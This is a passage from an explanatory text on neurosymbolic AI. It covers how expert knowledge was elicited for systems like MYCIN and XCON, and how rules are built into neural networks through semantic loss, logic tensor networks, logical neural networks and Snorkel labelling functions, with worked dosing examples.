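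Synergy is sometimes the wrong standard. Vaccaro and colleagues point out in the 2024 meta-analysis that law, ethics or safety can rule out full automation. If a doctor has to make the decision anyway, using the AI alone is not an option, and the fair test is augmentation, meaning whether the doctor does better with the AI than without it.

Finally, every number in this calculation comes from past cases. When a new drug interacts with the antibiotic, the model has no records to learn from, but a pharmacist who has read the trial results can write the rule on the first day. A table based on last year's patients would value that knowledge at zero.

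## Getting knowledge out of experts and into explicit form

A pharmacist who knows that a new drug interacts with the antibiotic has to put that knowledge into a form the system can use. The form determines how much of the knowledge is kept, who can check it, and how much work it takes to change later.

### Choosing a form

The antibiotic system could use any of six common forms.

| Form | Example | What it can express | Who can write it | Main cost |
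|---|---|---|---|---|
| If-then rule | "If clearance is below 30 ml per minute, halve the dose" | A conclusion that follows from stated conditions | An expert, with a little help | Small per rule, but large once hundreds of rules interact |
| Named concept | "Impaired kidney function" | A property people recognise but may struggle to define | Any expert who can label examples | Labelled examples for each concept |
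| Constraint | "No patient gets more than 2,000 mg a day" | A limit on acceptable answers, without a method for finding one | An expert, if the limit is clear | Computing time, when an answer must satisfy many constraints at once |
| Knowledge graph | "Vancomycin, cleared by, kidneys" | Facts about named things and the relations between them | Experts or clerks, once someone has fixed the names and relations | Agreeing on the names, then keeping thousands of facts current |
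| Program | A procedure that times doses around dialysis sessions | Steps, calculations and repetition | A programmer working with an expert | Programming and testing, and the expert may be unable to read the result |
| Formal specification | "For every possible patient, lower clearance never leads to a higher dose" | What a program must do on every input | Usually someone trained in formal logic | The most skilled work per statement |

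Most of these forms need a formal language, and Scaraggi and colleagues describe the main ones. Propositional logic combines statements that are either true or false. First-order logic adds variables, so one statement can cover every patient on dialysis. Fuzzy logic allows statements to be partly true, which makes it easier to combine with neural networks but loses some properties of classical logic. Temporal logic handles the order of events, such as a rule that a blood test must come before the third dose. A domain-specific language is a small programming language for a single field.

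More expressive languages take more skill to write and to read. If no pharmacist can read the specification, nobody who knows the medicine can check it for the translator's mistakes. A sensible default is therefore the simplest form that still lets experts read the result and recognise what they meant.

### How the early expert systems got their rules

Expert systems, which dominated AI in the 1980s, applied written rules to one case at a time. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that these systems did not hallucinate if their rules were correct, because every conclusion followed from identifiable knowledge by explicit steps.

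In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, a system that advised doctors on which antibiotics to give for serious infections. Specialists supplied the medical knowledge, and knowledge engineers turned it into rules. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of a 1984 book on the project, divides this process into three stages: choosing the concepts, writing the rules and refining them after the first results. In the refining stage, experts found it much easier to criticise the rules when looking at a specific patient than in the abstract. Early rules were often too general, and running real cases was the best way to find out where.

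Each MYCIN rule carried a number for how strongly its conclusion followed. Experts needed no more than four or five levels of strength, and choosing 0.7 instead of 0.8 did not harm the system's performance. But MYCIN stored different kinds of links in the same form, without recording why they held. "Streptomycin can cause deafness" states a cause, "all E. coli are gram-negative rods" states a definition, and a higher rate of E. coli infection among left-handed patients at one hospital is probably chance. MYCIN still gave good advice, but its rules were poor material for teaching students, and the team concluded that separating the types would make the rules easier to maintain.

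In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) tested MYCIN on ten difficult meningitis cases. Eight outside specialists rated its prescriptions alongside those of Stanford doctors and a medical student, without knowing that a program had taken part. The raters accepted 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions, compared with an average of 55.5% for five Stanford specialists and 62.5% for the best of the five. MYCIN's lead over the best specialist was only two ratings out of 80, so the study is good evidence that it matched the specialists but weak evidence that it beat them.

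MYCIN's developers never tried it on hospital wards. Doctors preferred to phone a specialist. A MYCIN consultation involved typing answers to 50 or 60 questions, although other computers in the same building already held some of the information.

XCON, originally called R1, was in use for longer. It checked and completed orders for computers made by the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), whose customers could choose from about 400 components and often left out an essential one. John McDermott, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, learned the basics from a DEC engineer and two manuals, and wrote a prototype with about 250 rules in three months of work.

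McDermott got the rest by running the program on orders and showing the results to DEC's experts, according to his 1981 article *The Formative Years*. When an expert found a mistake, the discussion usually produced several related rules as well as the correction. In five months the program grew to about 750 rules, or roughly five more per working day. Special situations took twice as many rules as the basic task. For two parts of the task, the experts swore they had already told him everything, but they hadn't.

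Six experts then checked the program's work on 50 recent orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. DEC put it into regular use, but between May and December 1980 staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. The causes fell fairly evenly into five groups, each affecting about 8% of orders. Two groups, wrong input and confusion on the part of the person reporting, did not involve the program's knowledge. Wrong or missing rules accounted for two more, and wrong component data for the fifth. The 50 test orders had covered only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations.

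XCON improved with use. According to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, it had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95–98% accuracy, and saved DEC an estimated $25 million a year.

### The knowledge-acquisition bottleneck

Extracting expertise and writing it down was slow work, which researchers called the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *What Should an LLM Know?*, report that knowledge engineers in the 1980s expected only 5 to 10 rules per expert per day.

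As the philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966, "we know more than we can tell". *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) argues that expert systems failed as a general approach because if-then rules captured only the shallowest and most regular layer of expertise. MYCIN's results count against a strong version of this claim, since its simple rules matched specialists on a narrow task. The claim is more convincing for broad tasks, where nobody can list the relevant considerations in advance.

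People also had to update the rules as the world changed. Polit writes in *R1 And Beyond* that maintenance is probably the largest cost of an expert system. DEC's engineers needed about a year, and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon, before they could maintain XCON themselves. The company later set up a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

*A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) cites DEC's estimate that 40–50% of XCON's product knowledge changed each year, and puts the number of rules at up to 6,000. If 6,000 rules changed at the same rate, somebody had to rewrite 2,400 to 3,000 of them a year, which would take 240 to 600 days at 5 to 10 rules a day.

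Their own system, which configured telephone equipment for AT&T, stated product knowledge largely as constraints. For example, one type of shelf has seven slots for two kinds of circuit pack, so the number of one kind can be at most seven minus the number of the other. The system used the same knowledge to design equipment and to check designs that customers sent in. With a little help, product experts from engineering and business backgrounds could understand this knowledge and spot misunderstandings when they reviewed it with the developers. Some AT&T products changed nearly as fast as DEC's, but the knowledge became easier to update.

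Cyc is the longest-running attempt to overcome the knowledge acquisition bottleneck by hand. American computer scientist Douglas Lenat started it in 1984 and led it until his death in 2023. Its staff used a formal logical language to write down everyday knowledge that textbooks leave out, such as the fact that a person cannot be in two places at once. Lenat hoped that Cyc would eventually know enough to learn most of the rest by reading. It grew to tens of millions of statements and found some commercial users, but people still had to supply much of its knowledge. One person writing ten rules a day, 220 days a year, would need about 455 years to write one million rules.

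### Letting a language model write the first draft

An expert can correct a language model's draft instead of starting from scratch. In *GOFAI meets Generative AI* (2025), researchers wrote prompts to cover a subject, collected the model's answers, then formalized and validated the knowledge before building an expert system from it.

*Elenchus* (2026) describes a system that keeps the expert involved throughout. The expert makes claims in ordinary language, an AI opponent challenges them, and the system builds a formal knowledge base from the exchange, so no knowledge engineer has to translate. MYCIN's developers had also tried to do without knowledge engineers, but largely failed.

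*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that language models can infer unspoken knowledge from examples of experts' decisions and put it into words. This could help when experts struggle to explain themselves. But several rules can fit the same past decisions, so an expert still has to judge whether the inferred rule makes sense for new cases.

*BC Protocol* (2026) trains a language model on structured dialogue between two experts, who can explain their reasoning in ordinary language instead of as if-then rules. The knowledge ends up in the model's weights, however, so the result is a centaur system only if the dialogue also produces something explicit that people can change.

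### Srinivasan and Menzies: what checking adds

Srinivasan and Menzies tested the draft-and-correct procedure on software configuration. A large program has many settings, and the only sure way to learn how well a combination works is to run it. Exploring 11 settings of one video encoder takes 1,536 hours. The researchers therefore allowed only 24 evaluations per trial. They ran every method 20 times on each of 49 datasets of recorded results, which made each evaluation a quick lookup.

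In the standard procedure, a trial began with four evaluated combinations. The language model GPT-OSS-120B saw the results and proposed four more, two that it expected to do well and two that it expected to do badly. A simple statistical program then chose the last 16 one at a time, learning from each result. The researchers compared three ways of giving the model knowledge before it made its proposals:

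- The model wrote its own rules for the task. In the fullest version, it then checked each of its four proposals against those rules and revised any that broke them.
- The researchers added documentation to the prompt, a summary of ten preliminary evaluations, or both. The preliminary evaluations counted towards the 24.
- Human experts corrected rules that the model had drafted.

Two important baselines were few-shot prompting, in which the model saw only the task description and the four starting examples, and EZR, an active learner that used no language model. An active learner uses the results so far to choose what to evaluate next.

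The score was the largest shortfall on any goal, on a scale from 0 (the best recorded value) to 1 (the worst). For example, a database setup that is 0.1 short on speed and 0.3 short on memory use scores 0.3. A statistical procedure then sorted the methods into groups for each dataset. A method "ranked best" if it was in the top group, which could include several methods.

| Method | Ranked best, 49 datasets | Mean score (lower is better) | Ranked best, 8 expert datasets |
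|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own rules, proposals checked | 44 | 0.186 | 5 |
| Model's own rules, unchecked | 36 | 0.199 | 5 |
| Few-shot prompting | 36 | 0.196 | 6 |
| EZR, no language model | 34 | 0.195 | 7 |
| Documentation in the prompt | 33 | 0.197 | 4 |
| Preliminary evaluations in the prompt | 33 | 0.196 | 3 |
| Random choice | 23 | 0.223 | 3 |
| Expert-corrected rules | not tested | not tested | 7 |

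Unchecked knowledge did no better than few-shot prompting. The model could write a sensible rule and then break it while producing four combinations at once. Checking the proposals one at a time helped most on datasets with more than 11 settings, where that version ranked best on 16 of 17, compared with 9 of 17 for documentation alone. The check took about three and a half minutes per trial and cost about half a cent.

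The mean score was only about 5% higher than with few-shot prompting. The count of 44 also depends on which methods are compared, and it fell to 39 when the researchers added another. They did not test having the model review its proposals without any rules, so part of the benefit may come from the review itself rather than the rules.

Nine unpaid experts, with two to 30 years of experience, took part in the human study. They covered eight datasets, and two of them worked separately on the same one. Each expert received up to ten draft rules by email and marked each one valid, invalid, unsure or in need of changes. One rule for the PostgreSQL database recommended keeping one protection against data corruption on after turning off another. The expert rejected it because the first makes little sense without the second.

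Later emails asked one question each, for example about a combination that had done worse than the rules predicted. Each expert exchanged 6 to 10 emails over 5 to 17 days. Each expert's first reply was at most 19 lines long, and later replies were one to three lines.

### Whether the experts were necessary

With the experts' corrections, the method ranked best on 7 of the 8 datasets. EZR, which used neither experts nor a language model, also ranked best on 7, so by that measure the supplied knowledge gave the method no advantage.

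The median scores favour the experts a little more. The expert-corrected rules beat both EZR and few-shot prompting on seven datasets and tied on the eighth. Their median was 0.114 against EZR's 0.123 on a simulation of flight-software development, and 0.124 against 0.155 on a simulation of software planning (lower is better). Seven wins and no losses are unlikely to be luck, although the researchers did not separately test the median differences. On a dataset about life expectancy, the model's own checked rules matched the experts' median.

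These gains may not all come from the experts. Of the 61 draft rules, the experts accepted 47 unchanged, modified eight, marked five as unsure and rejected one. The final rule sets held 56 rules, a net gain of only one over the 55 accepted or modified, though the 72 follow-up emails may also have improved the wording of other rules. The study did not run the removal test, which would have used the same draft rules without the experts' corrections. In the closest comparison, the model wrote its own rules and did not check its proposals, but it used a different prompt and produced different rules.

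The expert version also had extra help. To prepare the follow-up questions, the researchers looked up an estimated 6 to 48 results per expert, on top of the 24 evaluations in each trial. They discarded those results and kept only the experts' rules, but an expert asked about a failed combination still learns that it failed. The expert on the flight simulation did well after only six such lookups, which suggests that the lookups do not fully explain the expert version's results.

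EZR works because it can try 24 combinations and see how each one does. A hospital cannot try 24 doses on a patient to find the best one. The study is therefore a good reason to compare expert rules with a simple learner where trials are cheap and safe, but it provides much less evidence about fields where results arrive late or a wrong trial does harm.

### A procedure for eliciting knowledge

The expert systems and the newer studies suggest a practical order of work:

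1. Choose the cases first. Start with the groups of cases in which experts seem to know something the model lacks, and collect examples with known outcomes. Set some aside for testing.
2. Agree on the words. If "failing kidneys" means a clearance below 30 ml per minute, write that down before anyone writes a rule that uses the term.
3. Ask the expert for their most important rules before showing them a draft, to limit automation bias.
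4. Have a language model draft a short list of further rules, each with its conditions and a reason. Ten at a time is enough for one sitting. The expert marks each rule valid, invalid, unsure or in need of changes, and unsure rules stay out. Adding one or two rules that are known to be wrong shows whether the expert is reading carefully.
5. Run the rules on real cases and ask about one failure at a time. Each time, ask what related situations come to mind, because that is how McDermott got several rules out of a single mistake.
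6. Record each rule's author, date, reason and source, as MYCIN's developers did.
7. Keep every corrected case as a test, and rerun all of them after each change. A method called ripple-down rules makes this the main way of building the system. The expert adds a rule when a case goes wrong, and the system checks that cases it used to get right still come out right.
8. Plan for exceptions and for a rewrite. When McDermott's group rewrote XCON in 1980, with a fuller picture of the task, the rules shrank from about 750 to 500, even though the new version could do more.

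Experts will disagree, and averaging their answers can make things worse. If one pharmacist would halve the dose and another would leave it alone, the average is three quarters of the dose, which neither supports. It is better to find out first why they disagree. They may mean different things by the same word, or one may be considering a condition that the other left out.

In the Srinivasan and Menzies study, the two experts who shared a dataset disagreed about a draft rule that more changes to a project's requirements raise its cost and leave teams idle. One accepted the rule, and the other said it depends on the size of the change. Adding that condition to the rule settles this kind of dispute. But both experts' rule sets led to the same median result, so it is worth running both versions on the test cases before arguing at length.

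Sometimes test cases cannot settle a disagreement between experts. In the MYCIN evaluation, four of the eight outside specialists chose penicillin alone for one patient, while the other four added a second drug until the laboratory had identified the bacteria. They disagreed about how much risk to take while waiting. MYCIN's developers found no tool for reaching a consensus when experts think in different concepts, so they put one person, a "czar", in charge of keeping the rules consistent. That person should record the losing view and the reasons for it next to the rule, so that whoever revises the rule later can see what the alternatives were. If the choice is serious and depends on the patient, the system can show both options and leave the decision to the doctor.

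## Building the knowledge into a model during training

A builder can put a written rule into a network during training or apply it to the trained network's outputs. Using the rule in training changes what the network learns, and some methods let the network learn from unlabelled examples. The builder loses some control, however, because training can weaken or override the rule.

Scaraggi and colleagues describe two ways to build knowledge into a network during training. Loss constraining adds a penalty whenever the network's outputs break a rule. Structural constraining shapes part of the network so that its calculations follow the rule's logic. Data programming instead uses experts' rules to label the training examples and leaves the network's design unchanged.

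### Adding a penalty for broken rules

Training works by reducing a number called the loss, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, added a term for a logical rule:

total loss = ordinary loss + w × semantic loss

The builder chooses w, which sets how heavily the rule counts relative to the data. The semantic loss treats each output as a random draw of true or false, with the probability the network gives it. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the drawn values satisfy the rule.

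Suppose a network has separate outputs for giving a patient the full dose, half the dose or nothing, with values of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The pharmacists' rule that exactly one output must be true allows three combinations of true and false.

| Combination | Probability |
|---|---|
| Full dose only | 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.336 |
| Half dose only | 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.096 |
| No dose only | 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.056 |

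The rule therefore holds with probability 0.488, and the penalty is −ln 0.488, or about 0.72. If the outputs were 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the rule would hold with probability 0.684 and the penalty would fall to 0.38. Training on this penalty raises the largest output and lowers the other two.

Calculating the penalty doesn't require the correct dose, so it works for patients whose correct dose nobody has recorded. For the same reason, it gives the network no information about which dose is right. If this patient needs half the dose, the penalty pushes the network further towards the wrong answer, and only labelled examples can correct that.

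Listing every valid combination is practical for three outputs but not for a rule such as one about all routes through a city. Xu and colleagues compile such rules into a circuit that computes the same probability with far less arithmetic. For some rules, building the circuit also takes too much computation in theory.

### Rules that can be partly true

Semantic loss works on a fixed list of outputs. Logic tensor networks handle rules with variables, such as "every patient with failing kidneys gets a reduced dose", which cover patients the network has never seen. Serafini and d'Avila Garcez proposed the method in *Logic Tensor Networks* (2016), and Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues worked it out in full in a 2020 paper with the same main title.

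In this method, a neural network stands behind each property, such as "has failing kidneys", and returns a degree of truth between 0 and 1 for each patient. Arithmetic replaces the logical words:

- "not a" is 1 − a
- "a and b" is a × b
- "a or b" is a + b − ab
- "if a then b" is 1 − a + ab

For three invented patients, the dosing rule comes out like this.

| Patient | Failing kidneys | Reduced dose | Truth of the rule |
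|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1 − 0.9 + 0.72 = 0.82 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1 − 0.9 + 0.27 = 0.37 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 − 0.1 + 0.04 = 0.94 |

The rule's truth values for individual patients must then be combined into a single value for "every patient". Badreddine and colleagues use 1 − (the average of (1 − t)^p)^(1/p), where t is the rule's truth for each patient and p sets how strict "every" is. With p = 1 this is the plain average, 0.71. With p = 2 it is 0.62 and with p = 10 it is 0.44, and as p grows further it approaches 0.37, the lowest value for any patient. A builder can therefore give a firm rule a high p and a rule of thumb a low one. The loss is 1 minus the overall truth, so if this were the only rule, the loss at p = 2 would be 0.38. Labelled examples are also written as statements, such as "patient A has failing kidneys", so the network learns from rules and data together.

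Training can make the model's scores for patient B fit the rule better in two ways. It can raise "reduced dose" from 0.3 to 0.9, which raises the rule's truth value to 0.91. Or it can lower "failing kidneys" from 0.9 to 0.1, which raises the truth value to 0.93, but the model then misses the patient's illness. Labelled kidney cases are the main protection against this second change.

Partial truth also makes a rule's value depend on its wording. If a fact has truth 0.7, writing it as "a and a" gives 0.49, because "and" multiplies the two values. For comparison with semantic loss, Xu and colleagues tried to express "exactly one" in this kind of arithmetic. One version always came out as 1 and the other stayed within 0.01 of 1, so neither gave the network anything to learn from. Semantic loss gives logically equivalent statements the same penalty.

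Researchers are still extending logic tensor networks. *sLTN* (2026) adapts them to structured data, and *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026) applies them to predicting the course of business processes, such as loan applications.

### Networks built from logical operators

In *Logical Neural Networks*, Riegel, Gray and colleagues (2020) built networks in which every unit stands for one concept or one logical operator in a written formula. In an ordinary network, no single unit stands for a concept such as "failing kidneys". Gray now represents the Centaur AI Institute.

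Each unit holds a lower and an upper bound on how true its statement is. Bounds of 0 and 1 mean that nothing is known. Both bounds near 1 mean the statement is true, and both near 0 mean it is false. A lower bound above the upper bound indicates a contradiction.

Riegel and colleagues allow several systems of logic. In the one named after the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz, "if a then b" has the value 1 − a + b, capped at 1. An inference then takes three steps:

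1. "The kidneys are failing" is at least 0.9 true, and "if the kidneys are failing, reduce the dose" is at least 0.8 true. Nothing is known yet about "reduce the dose".
2. Since the rule is at least 0.8 true, 1 − a + b is at least 0.8, so b is at least a − 0.2.
3. Since a is at least 0.9, "reduce the dose" is at least 0.7 true.

If a premise is 0.9 true and a rule is 0.8 true, how true the conclusion is depends on the choice of logic. Taking the smaller of the two values gives 0.8, and multiplying them gives 0.72. Łukasiewicz logic, the most cautious of the three, gives 0.7, which is also the lowest probability the conclusion can have if the premise has probability 0.9 and the rule 0.8. This lower bound falls with each further rule, so if the next two rules are also 0.8 true, their conclusions are at least 0.5 and 0.3 true, respectively.

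The network also applies rules backwards. If "reduce the dose" is at most 0.1 true, the same rule means that "the kidneys are failing" is at most 0.3 true. The network passes bounds up and down its formulas until they stop changing. The bounds can only get tighter, so the process converges.

The network learns from contradictions between its rules and the data. Suppose a rule is at least 0.8 true and its condition is at least 0.9 true. "Reduce the dose" must then be at least 0.7 true, because 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 is 0.7, but a patient's record shows that it is at most 0.5 true. The gap of 0.2 is added to the loss. Training might close the gap by loosening the rule from 0.8 to 0.6, which lowers the minimum to 0.5. A pharmacist can see in the network which rule has weakened and decide whether the rule or the record was wrong.

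*Foundations of Reasoning with Uncertainty via Real-valued Logics* (Fagin, Riegel and Gray, 2020) supplied the theory behind this kind of reasoning. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published it in 2024, and the Centaur AI Institute lists it among its highlights. It gives a proof system that is sound, meaning it derives only what follows from the premises, and complete, meaning it can derive everything that follows. Earlier complete systems dealt only with fully true statements, while this one covers statements that are, for example, 0.7 true. It also allows some parts of a formula to count more than others, as logical neural networks do.

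Separate bounds on each statement's truth value can't capture how the values depend on one another. In Łukasiewicz logic, if "A or B" is exactly 0.5 true, the values of A and B must add up to 0.5. Recording only that each is at most 0.5 would wrongly allow both to be 0.3. Fagin and colleagues therefore use statements that specify the allowed combinations of values. A logical neural network stores separate bounds for each unit, so it can miss conclusions that depend on such combinations. The paper also gives an algorithm that decides whether a conclusion follows, but its running time can grow exponentially with the size of the formulas.

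The 2020 tests of logical neural networks mostly measured reasoning. On a benchmark of 102,707 facts about a university, the network found every correct answer to 14 queries and gave no wrong ones. Two of the three established reasoning programs in the comparison found 72% and 78% of the answers on average. The network also proved 25 theorems from a standard library, but these were all that remained of 937 problems after the researchers removed those with features the network could not handle. These tests do not show that a network with experts' rules in it predicts better than one trained on data alone.

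### Rules that label the training data

A labelling function is a short rule that votes on an example's label or abstains. An expert who writes one can cover thousands of examples, instead of labelling X-rays one at a time. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) presents a system that trains models from such functions, an approach called data programming. One of the paper's functions looks for the word "causes" between the name of a chemical and the name of a disease. It votes that the sentence reports a side effect if the chemical comes first, votes against if the disease comes first, and abstains if the word is missing.

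Functions disagree, and some are better than others. Suppose three of them vote on one sentence. The function that is right 90% of the time votes yes, and two that are right 60% of the time vote no. A majority vote says no. If the functions make their errors independently and the two answers are equally common, the votes support the opposite answer:

- If the true answer is yes, these votes have probability 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144.
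- If it is no, they have probability 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036.

The probability of yes is 0.144 ÷ (0.144 + 0.036), or 0.8.

This needs the accuracies, which Snorkel estimates without any correct answers from how often the functions agree. The good function agrees with each weak one on 58% of examples, because both are right on 54% and both are wrong on 4%. The two weak functions agree on 52%. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. Then 0.16 × 0.16 ÷ 0.04 is 0.64, whose square root is 0.8. Adding 1 and halving gives the good function's accuracy, 0.9. Snorkel fits a statistical model to all the votes at once, but it also relies on how often the functions agree.

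The method breaks down if functions duplicate each other. Ratner and colleagues describe five functions that always vote alike and are right half the time, alongside five independent ones that are right 99% of the time. A model that assumes all ten are independent will estimate that the identical functions are 100% accurate and the others are no better than chance. Snorkel therefore also searches for functions whose votes are too similar.

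Weighting helps most when each example gets a few conflicting votes. If few examples get more than one vote, there are few conflicts to resolve, and the majority is usually right when there are very many votes. In the six tasks of the 2017 evaluation, weighting raised the final model's score by 0.5 to 5.5 points over an unweighted average of the votes.

In the last step, Snorkel trains an ordinary network on the estimated labels, keeping a label such as "80% yes" as a probability instead of rounding it up. The network can learn signs that the functions don't cover. None of the team's 33 functions labelled the sentence "Myasthenia gravis presenting as weakness after magnesium administration", but the trained network correctly identified it as describing a side effect. In another task, 18 functions labelled X-rays using radiologists' written reports, and Snorkel used those labels to train a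 network on the X-rays alone. It scored 72.0 on a scale where 50 is chance, against 76.2 for a network trained on hand labels.

### The Snorkel user study

Ratner and colleagues invited 15 biomedical researchers to a two-day workshop to find out whether writing functions is a better use of people's time than labelling. All could program in Python, and 40% had little or no experience of machine learning. The task was to find mentions of married couples in news articles. The first day's seven hours covered the teaching and 2.5 hours for writing functions.

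For comparison, the team trained models on 15 sets of labels from paid online workers. Each set had about 2,500 labels, equivalent to seven hours of work at 10 seconds a label. The team measured performance with F1, which combines the share of reported couples that were real with the share of real couples found, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Labelling functions | Hand labels |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 2.5 hours of writing, within a 7-hour day | 7 hours |
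| Average F1 | 30.4 | 20.9 |
| Best F1 | 48.7 | 29.5 |
| Worst F1 | 12.0 | 11.7 |

Eight of the 14 participants who wrote labeling functions built models that matched or beat those trained on hand labels. A fifteenth participant declined to write any functions. Snorkel's paper reports that models were built 2.8 times faster, but this figure leaves out the time spent teaching participants. They would not need the teaching again for a second project, so the true advantage depends on how many projects people do.

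The study is weaker evidence about expertise than its description of the participants as subject-matter experts suggests. Biomedical researchers know no more about marriages in the news than anyone else, and the hand labels came from other people. The study compares a day of writing rules with a day of labelling by hand, and the result favours writing rules on a task where almost anyone can write them. Pooling people's knowledge also helped. When the team combined all 125 functions and allowed for their overlap, the combined votes scored 56.6, against 50.0 for the best individual's functions on the same measure.

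Labelling functions now often use evidence from machines. *SALUS* (2026) uses them to find mistakes in benchmarks that test how well AI turns questions into database queries, and their votes are based on evidence from AI agents. On 298 tasks that people had checked, removing one category of evidence lowered F1 (scored from 0 to 1) by up to 0.04. This measures the value of a kind of evidence, but to measure what people contribute, a builder has to remove the functions that experts wrote.

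### What is guaranteed after training

Knowledge that shapes training may have no hold on the finished model.

| Method | Where the rule goes | What holds afterwards | How to change a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic loss | A penalty on the outputs | The network breaks the rule less often | Edit the rule and retrain |
| Logic tensor networks | A penalty on how far the rules are from true | The network breaks the rules less often | Edit the rule and retrain |
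| Logical neural networks | The units of the network | Conclusions follow from the rules as they stand, but training can loosen the rules | Edit the formula or its bounds |
| Labelling functions | The labels of the training examples | Nothing, because the network can contradict every function | Edit the function, relabel and retrain |

Xu and colleagues trained a network to predict the shortest route between two points on a 4-by-4 grid, with a penalty for answers that were not connected routes. The penalty raised the share of valid routes from 7.0% to 69.9%, and the share of completely correct routes from 5.6% to 28.5%. Although the rule was exact and was applied throughout training, about 30% of answers still broke it. That error rate might be acceptable for planning deliveries, but not for enforcing a maximum drug dose in a hospital.

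A network can satisfy a rule while assigning the wrong meanings to the rule's symbols. This fault is called a reasoning shortcut, and *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) found it with both kinds of penalty.

The guarantee in a logical neural network covers only the reasoning, so a wrong rule or input still leads to a wrong dose, as with the pharmacists' dosing rules.

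If a model must never break a rule, the rule has to be enforced when the model gives its answer. According to the survey *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the main advantage of building knowledge into a model's structure is that the knowledge applies both in training and in use. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) compares a semantic loss, which only penalizes violations during training, with a layer that applies the rule while the network predicts.

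### When supplied knowledge helps

In the 2017 experiments, the rule was only that each picture shows exactly one thing. It helped most when labels were scarce. The network could also learn from thousands of unlabelled pictures.

| Pictures | Labels | Accuracy without the rule | Accuracy with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100 | 78.5% | 98.4% |
| Handwritten digits | All | 99.3% | 99.4% |
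| Clothing | 100 | 69.5% | 86.7% |
| Clothing | All | 89.9% | 89.8% |

The rule accounts for only part of the result in the first row. A penalty that contains no logic and only rewards the network for being confident reached 96.3% on the same digits, so the "exactly one" rule added about two points.

The last row shows why labels make this rule redundant. Every label satisfies the rule, so a network that fits the labels well does too. With outputs of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the penalty is only 0.04, which leaves almost nothing to correct.

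Recent results follow the same pattern, with more exceptions. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* uses language models to translate rules into formal constraints. When the translation matched the intended rule, adding a semantic loss changed F1 by 0.00 to 0.02 on average. On sudoku, where the rules tie every cell to many others, the gain was 0.11 to 0.15. Rules that tightly restrict the answer therefore seem to help more than rules that are already obvious from the data.

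Rules are not always more valuable when labels are scarce. *Prototype-Rule Neurosymbolic Regularization for Rank-Constrained Tensor Neural Networks under Label Scarcity* (2026) added a rule-based penalty to a small image classifier and tested it with different numbers of labels. The penalty helped on some datasets and hurt on others, and its effect did not shrink steadily as labels increased. The effect also depended on the type of network and on how the researchers split the data for testing. Most of the benefit came from the penalty during training, and little came from using the rules at prediction time. Builders therefore have to train a model with and without a rule to find out how much it helps.

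The natural measure for labelling functions is the crossover point, the number of hand labels at which hand labelling starts to do better. *Stronger Than You Think* (2025) found it below 200 on four of six older benchmark tasks, which suggests that an afternoon of labelling would have made the functions unnecessary. On two newer and more realistic tasks it was above 1,000, and on a third the hand labels never caught up, although fewer of them were available. Writing the functions more carefully also raised the crossover point considerably. Labelling 1,000 examples takes under three hours at Snorkel's 10 seconds a label, but more than 80 hours if a specialist needs five minutes for each.

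More data of the same kind does not help with cases the data do not contain. d'Avila Garcez expects rules with variables to help, but they do so only if the model still follows them in those cases. *Certified Correctness in Neural Constraint Reasoning Requires Symbolic Integration* (2026) reports that neural puzzle solvers that were almost perfect on familiar puzzles broke the rules of sudoku on puzzles of a different difficulty. The solver AKOrN still had about 10.5% violations with the maximum computing time and a vote among thousands of its attempts. SATNet, which has a softened version of the constraints built in, also failed to apply them reliably to unfamiliar puzzles. The paper argues for adding symbolic checks, but the sudoku results do not depend on that argument.

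Wrong knowledge does harm, especially if the builder enforces it strongly. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) warns that incorrect or overly strict constraints can lower performance and push answers away from what the data show. The weight w in the semantic loss and the strictness p in a logic tensor network therefore express how much people trust a rule. A small w lets plentiful data overrule a doubtful rule, but it would leave a warning about a new drug interaction, for which no data exist, with little influence.

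Large pretrained models have weakened the case for this kind of training. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) compared two methods of training specialised networks together with symbolic programs against an approach without training, which prompts a general-purpose model to recognise the symbols and leaves the rest to the program. On five benchmarks common in earlier work, the gap between the approaches shrank as the general-purpose models grew, so the paper argues that training specialised networks brings diminishing returns.

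That result makes the training less necessary, but the system still needs the program that supplies the reasoning. A hospital could ask a general model to read a patient's notes and report the kidney function, then have a program apply the pharmacists' written rules to the answer. This is easy to try before training anything, and the pharmacists can change a rule without retraining a model.

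## Enforcing the knowledge while the system runs

A rule that a model must never break, such as a maximum dose, needs a checker. The model proposes an answer, and an ordinary program built from the written rules then accepts it, rejects it, or returns an error to the model, which tries again.

In *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, Mättas, Järv and Tammet count a system as neurosymbolic only if explicit symbols constrain, check or otherwise take part in training or inference. Looking up a shop's refund policy before answering would not be enough to qualify a chatbot, but having a program test its answer against the policy in logical form would.

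### A refund policy in three rules

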